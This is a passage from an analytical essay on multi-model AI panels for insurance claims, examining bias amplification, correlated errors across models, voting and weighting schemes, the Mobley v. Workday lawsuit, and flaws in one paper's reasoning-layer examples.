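In a chain of four identical agents, the bias score rose along the chain for the eight models tested, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Giving the agents different professions or jobs didn't stop the rise, although an agent assigned to re-examine the earlier answers sometimes caused a dip. In a denser network of GPT-4o-mini agents, the score reached 1.69 times its starting value after one round and 2.01 times after two, then stayed at about 2.

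These results probably overstate the danger for an insurer. The prompts told the agents to consider age, race and gender, which an insurer would forbid. An uneven split can also be defensible, such as when a 50-year-old and a 90-year-old need the same kidney. Some of the growth in bias may only reflect models becoming more decisive after reading an argument. There is also an error in one transcript, where the fourth agent answers a question about whom to date as if it were about insurance claims for water damage.

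In a small but more worrying trial, the researchers added a sentence to a visa scenario saying that young people are often behind innovative achievements. The first agent then strongly favoured the youngest candidate, and the later agents did so even more. Without the sentence, the split was balanced. For an insurer, an innocent remark in a retrieved guideline could have a similar effect.

Results from other experiments are more mixed. In *The Social Cost of Intelligence*, Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave questions with two stereotyped answers and a correct "unknown" to one agent or to four that talked to each other. Their score is the share of conversations that end without any agent choosing a stereotype. On the BBQ benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.931 both alone and as a cooperating group of four whose agents had no group identities. This score is harder for a group to reach, because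 all four agents have to avoid the stereotype. Four agents that each succeeded independently 93.1% of the time would score only $0.931^4 \approx 0.75$.

When the researchers gave the agents conflicting social identities and told them to compete, the score fell from 0.864 for one agent to 0.267 for four, well below the 0.56 expected if the agents failed independently. Few companies would build a claims system that way, so a test with five cooperating GPT-4o-mini agents is more relevant, though these agents also had conflicting identities. They scored 0.818 when each agent read all the others' answers and 0.869 in a chain. New stereotypes also appeared mostly in the first round of exchange. Both results support Bandara and colleagues' decision to keep the panel models from seeing each other's answers.

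In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) secretly instructed some agents to favour one gender in borderline cases when predicting whether students would pass mathematics. Their bias score adds the fall in predicted failures for the favoured group to the rise for the other group. In a system with three agents running Gemini 3, instructing one agent at a time to favour women produced scores of 0.077, 0.103 and 0.008, which add up to 0.188. Instructing all three at once produced a score of 0.366.

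Wu and colleagues conclude that biased agents have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. Their own table supports this for only two of the five models. One of the two is GPT-5.4, with a joint effect of 0.103 against a sum of 0.070. The joint effect was smaller than the sum for DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.6+ and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and for Claude it was about half the sum.

*Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2026) describes several reasons why models' answers can shift when they discuss a question. The shift can come from the model's default opinion, from a habit of agreeing with whatever statement the prompt contains, or from anchoring on the first speaker. Growth in bias along a chain is therefore weak evidence that the exchange created the bias. A control run, in which the same model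 answers the same question several times without reading other answers, would help separate these causes.

### What a mixed panel can cancel

Bandara and colleagues count bias among the faults that their panel and reasoning layer reduce. Whether that works depends on where the bias comes from. Suppose model $i$ treats two groups differently by $g_i$ percentage points, of which $s$ is common to all models and $u_i$ is peculiar to that model. The average over three models is

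$$\bar g = s + \frac{u_1 + u_2 + u_3}{3}$$

If $s = 3$ and the peculiar parts are 4, −1 and −3, the models' gaps are 7, 2 and 0. Their average is 3, because the peculiar parts cancel and leave only the shared part. The panel improves on the worst model, but an insurer that had found the third model would have no gap.

Majority voting can widen a gap that all the models share, especially on borderline claims, where judgement matters most. If each model independently approves a claim with probability $p$, a majority of three approves it with probability $3p^2 - 2p^3$. If every model approves borderline claims 55% of the time for one group and 45% for the other, the majority approves about 57.5% and 42.5%, so the gap grows from 10 points to 15. For easy claims, with approval rates of 95% and 85%, the gap shrinks from 10 points to about 5.

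Bandara and colleagues' reasoning model builds on what the other models agree on and discards outliers, though it doesn't count votes. If two of three models are biased against clumsy English, the third model's fair answer is the outlier and could be discarded.

The most direct test of mixed panels comes from Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*. They built 20 panels of three different models each, drawn from ten models by five companies. The panels predicted from short profiles whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars or was a high credit risk, and the researchers compared accuracy for men and women. Each panel used two forms of discussion. In one, agents refined each other's answers from the start, and in the other, each wrote a draft before seeing the rest. Three of the income panels show how much the outcome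 varied (gaps in percentage points):

| Panel | Gap of each model alone | Gap after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 10.9, 10.8, 11.5 | 13.3 or 13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 9.5, 10.8, 10.9 | 9.2 or 7.7 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.9, 15.8, 8.0 | 8.0 or 9.9 |

Across all the panels, the median accuracy gap fell by 3% for income and 8% for credit compared with a member model on its own. But in the worst 5% of comparisons, it rose by at least 38% for income and 45% for credit. The gap in precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) rose slightly at the median and about tenfold in the most extreme cases.

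The most extreme figures need caution, because a relative increase becomes huge when the member model's own gap is close to zero. The income test also used only 488 people, so a handful of answers can move a gap by two points. These panels discussed their answers and had no reasoning layer, so the experiment doesn't directly test Bandara and colleagues' design, but it does undermine the assumption that mixing models makes a system fairer. An insurer would have to measure the whole panel's bias, because the members' separate scores didn't predict it.

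Li, Gao and Wang's results for their one mixed system support the same conclusion. The DeepSeek-R1 agents ended at 1.20 times their initial bias and the GPT-4o-mini agents at 2.04 times. A mixture of the two ended at 1.44 times, which is better than GPT-4o-mini alone but worse than DeepSeek-R1 alone.

Language models also appear to share a bias toward text written by language models. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had five models choose between two descriptions of the same product, one by a person and one by a language model. When GPT-4 had written the model's version, the models chose it 89% of the time and human raters chose it 36% of the time. The figures were 78% and 61% for scientific abstracts, and 70% and 58% for film summaries. The human figures are rough because only 13 people took part. Some models also tended to pick whichever text came first, so the researchers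 showed each pair in both orders.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed these data to see whether each model favoured its own writing in particular. On average, a model chose its own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected from the text's general popularity and the model's general habits, a difference that could easily be chance ($p = 0.14$). The data can't rule out an effect below about 4 points. But every model, whoever made it, chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time, so using a panel of different models would hardly cancel that preference.

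Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, objects that nobody told the models who had written each text, so they may not have been responding to AI authorship itself. The difference hardly matters to a customer. If models rate polished, model-like prose as more convincing for any reason, a person who describes a wet kitchen in their own words could do worse than a neighbour who asked a chatbot to write the claim. No one has tested this on insurance claims, where the content should count for more than in an advertisement.

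A check that isn't a language model seems to help more. Wu and colleagues added a conventional statistical predictor to their system. When the predictor and the language model agreed on pass or fail, the system used the predictor's probability; otherwise, a judge model decided. When one prediction agent was biased, this reduced the effect of the bias by 74% on average. It worked less well when every agent was biased, because more cases went to the judge, which was also biased. A predictor trained on the insurer's own past decisions could introduce the bias in those decisions.

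### What one file can't show

Suppose the agent asks for extra evidence on 12% of claims in fluent English and 18% of those in clumsy English. In each request it cites a real problem, such as a blurred photograph or a missing date. An auditor who reads the requests one by one may find them all justified and miss the bias, because they don't show that the agent accepted blurred photographs from other customers.

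Even a comparison needs enough files. With 100 claims in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 5 percentage points, so a gap of 6 could easily be chance. With 1,000 in each group it is about 1.6 points, and chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A full trace of the refused kitchen claim adds nothing to this test. The auditor needs a few facts about everyone:

- which group each person belongs to, or a reasonable stand-in for it
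- every person who entered the process, including those who gave up when the agent asked for more evidence
- the result at each stage, and whether the tool in question was actually used
- the version and settings of the system at the time
- facts that could justify a difference, such as the type of damage and the amount claimed

The first item is awkward because a company that wants to treat customers equally may avoid recording their ethnicity or disability. Someone would have to rate the letters for clumsy English without knowing the outcomes.

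A paired test avoids part of the problem. The auditor writes the same claim in fluent and in clumsy English, keeping the facts identical, and runs each version many times. Researchers have long tested employers in a similar way, by sending identical applications under different names. A paired test can reveal a bias from a single claim, but only for traits that someone thought to vary, and it won't show how old notes affect real customers.

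### Mobley v. Workday

A US federal court is now considering who was actually scored. Derek Mobley, who says he is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday over its hiring tools in 2023 (WSB-TV, 2026, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*). He alleges that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*). The judge's refusal to dismiss claims in the case was reported in June 2026 (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

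The current dispute is over whether applicants can sue as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings of 10 November 2026. In one, Workday opposes nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability that could include millions of applicants at hundreds of employers. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". In the other filing, it asks the court to break up a group of more than 15,000 people with age claims, which the court had provisionally approved in May 2025. Workday argues there is no evidence that its AI scored them.

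The company also points out that the case concerns three features, that two companies built them and trained them on different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. One compares a CV with a job advert, another measures how well an application fits the job, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters.

Pooling results across employers can be seriously misleading. If older applicants more often apply to very selective employers, their overall pass rate will be lower even if every employer treats all ages alike. But looking at each applicant or employer separately can miss a real gap, because a rejected applicant sees only their own rejections and a small employer may have too few applicants to detect one. To settle this, the court would need records of which feature scored which applicant, under which settings, and what happened next.

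The court has not yet decided whether the tools discriminated. The hearing on the age group is scheduled for 9 March 2027 (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). A Connecticut law that took effect on 1 October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

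## Do different models make different mistakes?

The panel caught the invented exclusion in the kitchen claim only because models A and B did not make the same mistake as model C. A panel's value therefore depends on how often its models get the same file wrong.

Suppose the only question is whether to pay, and each of three models is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three models are right or exactly two are:

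$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 \approx 0.90$$

If an insurer uses three models that are each right on 80% of files, and their errors are independent, a majority vote raises accuracy to almost 90%. If the models always fail on the same files, accuracy stays at 80%, and the insurer has paid for two extra models that don't improve it.

Real panels fall somewhere in between. The correlation of errors, $r$, is 0 when one model's mistakes give no hint about another's, and 1 when the models always fail together. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, describes the middle ground by letting questions vary in difficulty, so that a hard file tends to defeat every model at once. For three models that are each right 80% of the time, Liu's formulas give these results:

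| | $r = 0$ | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 89.6% | 81.6% | 80% |
| All three agree | 52% | 76% | 100% |
| Right when all three agree | 98.5% | 88.4% | 80% |
| Right when they split two to one | 80% | 60% | no splits |

At a correlation of 0.5, voting improves accuracy by less than two percentage points. Unanimous agreement is also weaker evidence that the answer is correct. The majority is wrong on 18.4% of files, and on nearly half of those (8.8% of all files) all three models are wrong together, so the auditor sees no disagreement that would flag the error.

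### Thirty answers worth fewer than two

When models estimate an amount, the panel can average their answers instead of voting. A formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent answers that would be as accurate, in mean squared error, as $N$ correlated ones:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)r}$$

As $N$ grows, this approaches $1/r$. At a correlation of 0.5, even an enormous panel is worth no more than two independent answers.

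Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured $r$ on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities such as the coffee drunk at a conference. Fifteen open-weight models answered 529 of these questions, each about 350 times per model. The researchers measured errors in powers of ten, so a guess of 1,000 for a true value of 100 is off by 1. Between answers from different models, errors correlated at 0.591, and for 30 such answers the formula gives

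$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{30}{1 + 29 \times 0.591} \approx 1.65$$

Errors in answers from the same model correlated at 0.906, so 30 such answers are equivalent to only 1.10 independent ones. Three answers from three different models would be equivalent to 1.37. Mixing models helps more than repeating one, but both approaches give far fewer independent answers than the number collected.

Most of a model's error on a question was the same every time it answered, and averaging removes only the scatter around that shared error. Averaging the answers of 30 copies of one model reduced error by a median of 1.7% compared with a single answer. If the answers had scattered evenly around the truth, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. Every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but this explained only about a sixth of the shared error.

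When five copies of a model read each other's estimates and revised their own twice, the spread of their answers shrank by 93%, but their shared error hardly changed. Discussion made the answers look better without improving them much, which is another reason to keep panel members from seeing each other's answers.

The models in this study had at most 72 billion parameters and ran with their reasoning modes off, so current models' errors may well correlate differently. Mistakes in the answer key could also make models look alike. An audit flagged 5.5% of the questions for possible answer-key mistakes, but removing them changed the shared error only slightly.

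### Picking the same wrong option

The broadest measurement comes from Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used two public leaderboards on which many models had answered the same multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. They left out questions that both got right because these account for most of the agreement between two good models.

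| | Hugging Face leaderboard | Helm leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong option, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if wrong models picked at random | 13% | 33% |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than they would have by picking at random. In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between them. An insurer could have used those two models for independent opinions, with no way to tell from their labels that they so often chose the same wrong answer.

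Models made more similar errors when they came from the same company, had the same base architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for these factors. On Helm, their regression implies that two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both get wrong. If each model is one standard deviation more accurate, the figure is about 74%.

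That trend may be partly an artefact. Kim and colleagues note that their measure treats all wrong options alike, although some are nearly right and better models will tend to choose those. An error in the answer key would have a similar effect, because two models that both gave the correct answer would count as making the same mistake.

Their third data set is closer to a claims decision. Twenty models scored how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers scored a quarter of the 1,800 CV-job pairs by hand. A model's error was its score minus the human score. For a typical pair of models from different companies, these errors correlated at about 0.65. Part of this correlation may come from the human scores, since one unusually harsh human rating makes all the models look too generous.

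Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. This judge counted shared mistakes as correct, so it overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. It also underrated stronger models.

The other consequence concerned hiring. In a simulation, each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by its own model. If 20 firms had ranked people at random, only $0.75^{20} \approx 0.3\%$ of applicants would have received no interviews. With a randomly chosen model at each firm, about 20% received none. Some of those people were presumably unsuitable, so the figure doesn't measure mistakes, but it does show how similar the firms' rankings were. A customer who takes a refused claim to a complaints body could meet the same problem if that body uses a similar model.

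In a fuller version, each firm had one vacancy and applicants chose among their offers. Firms were worst at hiring the applicants humans rated highest when they all used the same model. They did best when they used the latest model from each developer. Those models made more similar errors than randomly chosen ones, but their accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity. Applicants who found a job did better when all the firms shared a model, because the same people received several offers and could choose among them.

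### 125 votes on a yes-or-no question

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether polling models works on questions where no proof checker or test run can confirm the answer. They asked five open-weight models from three families each yes-or-no question 25 times, for a total of 125 votes per question. The set had 100 questions each on general facts, common sense and events after the models' training data ended, plus 35 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

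The researchers tried a majority vote and four other rules for combining answers, and none consistently beat a single answer. On questions about future events, every rule did about as well as chance. Weighting votes by the models' stated confidence didn't help, because confidence was a poor guide to whether an answer was right.

The Surprisingly Popular rule can in principle select the right answer even when only a minority gives it. Each respondent also predicts how the others will vote, and the answer that gets more votes than predicted wins. Suppose 80% of people say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but the average prediction was that 92% would. "No" then gets 20% of the vote instead of the predicted 8%, so it wins, and it is correct because the capital is Harrisburg. The rule needs a minority that answers correctly and expects to be outvoted, and there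 was rarely such a minority among the models. They predicted each other's answers better than they judged their own correctness.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether shared knowledge explained the similarity by giving models 10,000 strings of random characters and telling them to choose A, B, C or D. No choice was correct, yet some pairs of models agreed well above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of up to 0.35. Models apparently react to text in similar ways even when knowledge can't help them answer. The test doesn't measure how much this contributes to errors on a real claim, where the models have a policy and an invoice to read.

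The data do not fully support the general conclusion. Humanity's Last Exam excludes questions that leading models could answer, so most models were likely to get the 35 questions wrong. On the general facts, taking the majority of 25 answers raised one model's accuracy from 74% to 80%, but with 100 questions that gain could be chance.

The common-sense results look odd. One model was right in 65% of its individual answers, but its majority answer was right on only 41% of questions. That is possible only if the model split almost evenly on most questions. In that case, its leading answers should have changed often between the two temperature settings, but across the models, leading answers on this test changed in just 1.5% of cases. A scoring fault seems more likely than so many near-even splits.

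Yes-or-no questions are in one respect the least favourable case for polling, because they have only one wrong answer, which gets all the mistaken votes. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, however, describe them as the most favourable case.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) tested newer models on questions with more options. The 15 models answered 305 questions, each with four options, without internet access. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%, and three other models also beat the vote.

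The vote scored nearly ten points above the 15 models' average of about 74.6%, which is the score to expect from a model picked at random. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help, which is correct for someone who already knows which model is best.

They also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the panel knew the answers but couldn't pick them out. But if fifteen people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on $1 - 0.75^{15} \approx 98.7\%$ of questions, so the figure is weak evidence that the panel knew the answers.

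There is better evidence that models share errors. On the questions that models missed, an average of 87% of the failing models chose the same wrong option. This figure isn't comparable with the 60% on Helm because it seems to be the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, which is automatically high when only one or two models fail.

Such errors can come from missing information. Two of the hardest questions referred to an administrative resolution that the prompt did not include, and another depended on a court ruling too recent for the models' training data. Adding more models can't fill gaps like these. Bandara and colleagues' panel is vulnerable to them by design, because every member receives the same context. If the orchestration layer leaves out an amendment to the kitchen policy, all three models will probably misjudge the claim, and they may well give the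 same wrong answer.

### Where the right answer collects the votes

The results favour a mixed panel on mathematics problems with many possible answers. Liu took 12 candidate answers per problem from one model, Qwen3-235B. Liu then had three models from other companies solve each problem without seeing the candidates or each other's work, and selected the candidate that most of them had also reached. The baseline was Qwen's own most common answer.

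On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the panel raised accuracy from 36.7% to 56.7%. No method could have done better from those candidates, because none of the 12 was right on the remaining problems. On 674 olympiad problems, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 72.6%. The panel also did at least as well as four models trained specifically to grade answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose only 2.6 points, which could be chance.

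Liu explains the gains by the correlation of errors, which averaged 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between models of different families. Even at 0.47, voting on a yes-or-no question would help little. But a competition problem has hundreds of possible wrong answers, so three models that all fail usually give three different numbers, and even two matching answers are good evidence that the answer is correct.

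This can be put into a formula. If $p$ is the chance of a right answer on a given question, $M$ the number of models and $s$ the chance that a mistaken model gives the most common wrong answer, then all of them agree on that answer with probability

$$s^M \times E\big[(1-p)^M\big]$$

where $E$ is the average over questions. For the three models in the opening example, with a correlation of 0.5, the second factor is 8.8%. On a yes-or-no question $s$ is 1, so the panel is unanimous and wrong on 8.8% of files. If the panel must instead name the exact amount and $s$ falls to 0.5, the figure is $0.125 \times 8.8\% = 1.1\%$. An insurer that runs a panel should therefore ask for the amount and the clause, and not just for "pay" or "refuse".

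The measured rates of unanimous error fit this pattern. Four models agreed on a wrong answer for 0.4% of problems on the mathematics test MATH-500, 3% on GPQA and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

Liu read all six such cases on GPQA. Two were right answers in a format that the grader rejected. In the other four, the models had all made the same assumption or left out the same detail. For example, they all gave an energy per mole where the answer key gave it per gram. The slow-leak exclusion could easily be an error of this kind. Many household policies exclude gradual leaks, so several models might assume that this one does too.

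Liu's results warrant some caution. The baseline was one model, and the other three may simply have been better at some of the problems. When all four models voted directly on the AIME problems, they scored 70%, and removing either Qwen or DeepSeek raised that to 77%. The GPQA scores are also strangely low, at about 36%, while the older GPT-4.1 scored 48% in another study. Liu also acknowledges that voting doesn't beat the strongest model when the models differ greatly in strength.

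### Weights instead of votes

A panel can also give some models' opinions more weight than others. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models to estimate the probability of various events on a prediction market. He scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. On 94 questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended, a plain average of the 15 forecasts scored 0.313. A logistic regression that had learned a weight for each model from 160 earlier questions scored 0.241, better than any single model.

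The weights had little to do with how accurate each model was. Models whose errors differed from the others' received larger weights, although with only 15 models that link could be chance. Nine models received negative weights, so the program lowered its forecast when they gave an event a high probability. If the link is real, a mediocre model that makes unusual mistakes can be worth including in a panel.

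However, answering 50% to every question would score 0.25. The plain average did worse than that and the learned weights did only slightly better, so much of the improvement may come from pulling overconfident forecasts towards 50%.

In theory, the choice between accuracy and diversity depends on the correlation. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that if errors are independent, the best panel of a given size simply consists of the most accurate models. If errors are correlated, a less accurate model can add more, and there is a limit to what any number of models can achieve. For models with accuracy $\alpha$ and equal correlation $\rho$ between them, the error rate never falls below

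$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here $\rho$ describes a hidden difficulty score behind the errors, so it isn't the same number as $r$. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the limit is about 11.7%. An unlimited supply of such models would still make more errors than three independent ones, which are wrong 10.4% of the time.

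### Better than the average member, rarely better than the best

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from the baseline.

| Test | Panel compared with typical members | Panel compared with the best member |
|---|---|---|
| Colombian law, vote of 15 models | 84% right, against an average of 75% | 84% right, against 91% |
| Fermi problems, mixtures of up to five models | Error about 6% lower | No mixture significantly better than the most accurate model |
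| Short programs, four models | 91% right, with members between 81% and 93% | 91% right, against 93% |
| Forecasts, learned weights for 15 models | Better | Better than every model |

A panel usually does better than a model an insurer picks at random, but worse than the one it would choose after careful testing. The exception needed past questions with known outcomes, which an insurer could also use to find its best model. A panel is therefore most useful to someone who can't tell in advance which model is strongest.

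Models are also more likely to give the same wrong answer when there are only two or four options than when there are many possible answers, as with a number or a whole program. A claims agent has to give both kinds of answer, because the payout is a number and whether a burst hose counts as a slow leak is a yes-or-no question.

Judging by the leaderboards, upgrading every model on a panel will reduce errors but also make the panel less useful. Suppose two models both fail on 15% of files and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, so they share an error on 9% of all files. If better models both fail on only 5% but give the same wrong answer on 80% of those, the shared errors drop to 4%. The insurer is clearly better off, but a panel will miss a larger share of the remaining mistakes.

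### Agreement as proof, disagreement as a warning

An insurer can use a panel of models in two ways. It can treat agreement as proof and automatically pay or refuse a claim whenever the models agree. Or it can treat disagreement as a warning and send those claims to a claims handler, without assuming that the models are right when they agree.

When a model gives the same answer repeatedly, that is only weak evidence that the answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to GPQA and AIME questions, which 53 participants in a graduate computing course had collected by putting each question to a GPT-4.1 model 50 times. Answers that a model repeated more often were more likely to be right, but the rank correlation was only 0.20 to 0.59. Agreement was most misleading for the largest model. On GPQA, it gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in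 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong.

That is agreement within one model, which is less informative than agreement between different models. But in a smaller check, Ding found that GPT and Claude models also chose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance, at least for the two smaller Claude models. All the GPT models Ding tested are old by now, and newer ones may be better calibrated.

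Disagreement does better as a warning. Liu's percentages for a panel of four models imply the following counts, where an error means that the panel's most common answer was wrong:

| Test | Questions with any disagreement | Panel errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 15% | 20 of 22 |
| Short programs (HumanEval+) | 10% | 8 of 15 |
| MMLU-Pro | 52% | 399 of 542 |
| GPQA | 87% | 119 of 125 |

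On MATH-500, a person who reviewed the 15% of problems with any disagreement would have seen nine in ten of the errors. On GPQA, the models disagreed so often that reviewing only the disagreements would have saved hardly any work. On the programming tasks, nearly half of the failures came from panels whose programs had all behaved identically on the shared test inputs. An insurer can't know which of these results to expect without testing the method on its own claims.

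The conference version of Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' paper, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, takes a similar position. It rejects agreement as proof but accepts that polling may help flag questions for extra checks, such as a search for evidence or a human review.

Using disagreement between models as a warning can also reduce the number of calls. Liu asked two models first and called the full panel of four only when they disagreed. This matched the full panel's accuracy on all five tests. It took an average of 2.2 calls per problem on MATH-500 and 3.4 on GPQA, instead of four. The drawback is that when the first two models make the same error, the other two aren't called to check the answer.

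The warning may not require different models. On the AIME problems, Liu found that using a mixed panel produced the right answer more often than asking one model repeatedly, but that the repeated answers were better for separating reliable results from unreliable ones. That favours asking one model repeatedly if the main aim is to find which files need a human, though a test of only 30 problems is weak evidence.

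### A test on 1,000 settled claims

Almost none of this evidence comes from decisions like the kitchen claim, where the models are given the relevant documents. An insurer could gather such evidence from about 2,000 settled claims for which experienced handlers agree on the right outcome. It would use half of the claims to choose its best model and the panel, and the other half to compare the two. If it used the same claims for both steps, a model could appear to be the best through luck.

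On the remaining 1,000 claims, it would compare three set-ups with the same number of model calls: three different models once each, the best model three times, and the best model once, with its other two calls used to check the answer against the policy text. Each set-up would return an amount and the policy clause that supports it. If two set-ups differ in correctness on 80 claims, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is $\sqrt{80}/1000$, or about 0.9 percentage points, so a real gap of two or three points should be visible.

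Besides comparing accuracy, the insurer should count the files on which all three answers are wrong in the same way, and have each set-up flag the 10% of files where its answers are least certain. If the mixed panel flags a larger share of its errors than the resampled model does, different models are worth their cost for detecting errors, even if the panel's decisions are no better.

Ordinary claims might include too few cases that would reveal the models' shared assumptions, so the insurer should add some. It could take 200 policies that exclude slow leaks, delete the exclusion and submit claims for slow leaks. Those claims should now be paid, but a model that assumes the usual exclusion instead of reading the policy will refuse them. If the three models mostly refuse the same claims, the panel would also have approved the invented exclusion in the kitchen case.

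## Does a central reasoning model remove errors or add its own?

When the models on a panel disagree, the design proposed by Bandara and colleagues has one reasoning model choose between their answers. That model can correct a mistake, pass it on or make a new one. The paper reports that this reasoning layer substantially reduces hallucinated statements compared with a single model, but it gives no error rates for either. Its evidence is a set of worked examples, which are still worth checking line by line because they show the panel's answers next to the reasoning model's output.

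### Six inflamed teeth in the lower jaw

In the dental example, three image models graded gum inflammation tooth by tooth, from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). Comparing their answers with the correct grades, which the paper also gives, produces this result:

| Model | Upper jaw (six inflamed teeth) | Lower jaw (six inflamed teeth) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixtral | Found six, graded six correctly | No answer |
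| Qwen2 | Found six, graded five correctly | No answer |
| Llama-Vision | Found six, graded four correctly, one false finding | Found six, graded four correctly |

The reasoning model was highly confident of mild to moderate inflammation in the upper jaw, and it rightly doubted the false finding there that only Llama-Vision had reported. It applied the same logic to Llama-Vision's findings in the lower jaw, calling them less reliable and recommending that a clinician re-examine the area or take more images. But Llama-Vision was right that those six teeth were inflamed, and they included the only severe cases in the mouth.

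The reasoning model wrongly treated two missing answers as disagreement. The prompt asked for a grade for each visible tooth, so a model that considered the lower jaw healthy should have written zeros. The reasoning model also missed an error that was detectable without the photograph. Llama-Vision had listed tooth 13 in the lower jaw, although in standard dental numbering 13 is an upper canine, and the reasoning model repeated this without comment. It probably couldn't look at the teeth itself, because although its prompt lists the photograph as an input, the model is gpt-oss, which OpenAI released as text-only.

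Bandara and colleagues could fairly reply that a cautious system should ask for a second look. A dentist who relied on Pixtral alone would have had no hint of a problem in the lower jaw, while one who relied on Llama-Vision alone would have learned about all twelve inflamed teeth, plus one false alarm. The harm depends on what happens next. Software that acted only on high-confidence findings would ignore the worse half of the disease.

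### A hallucination in the reasoning layer

The radio example is harder to defend because the reasoning model added errors of its own. Two models answered "SSVT unknow" and the third answered "unknown", the label for signals that match no known class. The reasoning model misreported Qwen's answer as plain "SSVT" and described Qwen as confident. It then expanded SSVT as "Sudden Signal Variation Transient", although none of the three answers contains that phrase and the prompt forbade outside knowledge. A few sentences later, its output expressed doubt about whether SSVT was a standard term.

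The reasoning model concluded, with some uncertainty, that the majority pointed to SSVT, and it recommended further analysis. According to the paper, signals that several models describe as unknown should get a high-confidence anomaly label, and here all three had used that word. The reasoning model introduced an unsupported statement, the kind of error it is supposed to filter out, although its conclusion was tentative and the text looks more like working notes than a final report.

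In the psychiatric example, the same tendency to add knowledge was useful. A patient described flashbacks after an accident and avoided driving. Two models diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder and one answered "Unknown". The reasoning model compared the symptoms with diagnostic criteria from its training, although its prompt barred external clinical facts. It identified acute stress disorder as a similar condition that occurs within a month of the trauma, and flagged that the conversation gave no timeframe. It still chose post-traumatic stress disorder, which matched the recorded diagnosis. A vote would have given the same answer without revealing that the date of the accident was missing.

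One of the central model's reasons was weaker, because it counted the two matching answers as confident when the panel's prompt included an instruction not to express doubt. Although the paper is about traceable decisions, it is also unclear which model did the reasoning, because the results name OpenAI's o3 and the surrounding text names gpt-oss.

In the podcast example, about an immigration operation in Charlotte, two drafts mentioned "scores" of agents and the third said there could be hundreds. The final script kept "scores". It also kept a claim about videos of arrests that appeared only in OpenAI's draft, and dropped a claim about fears of racial profiling that appeared only in Llama's. Neither claim conflicted with the other drafts. The drafting models had the articles and instructions to use nothing else, but the reasoning model received only the drafts, so it could not check whether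 those instructions had been followed.

The paper describes a final report for the reflex workflow that includes recovery recommendations, although the panel's prompt forbids treatment recommendations. Either a panel model did not follow its prompt or the reasoning model added the advice. The reasoning prompts for reflexes and teeth also allow an optional "real observation" as input. This observation may contain the correct answer, so a fair accuracy test would have to withhold it.

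The best general defense of the paper is that its aim was to demonstrate transparency more than accuracy, and the examples do support that aim. Readers can find these faults only because the design keeps the panel's answers. But five selected examples can't show whether the reasoning layer corrects more errors than it makes.

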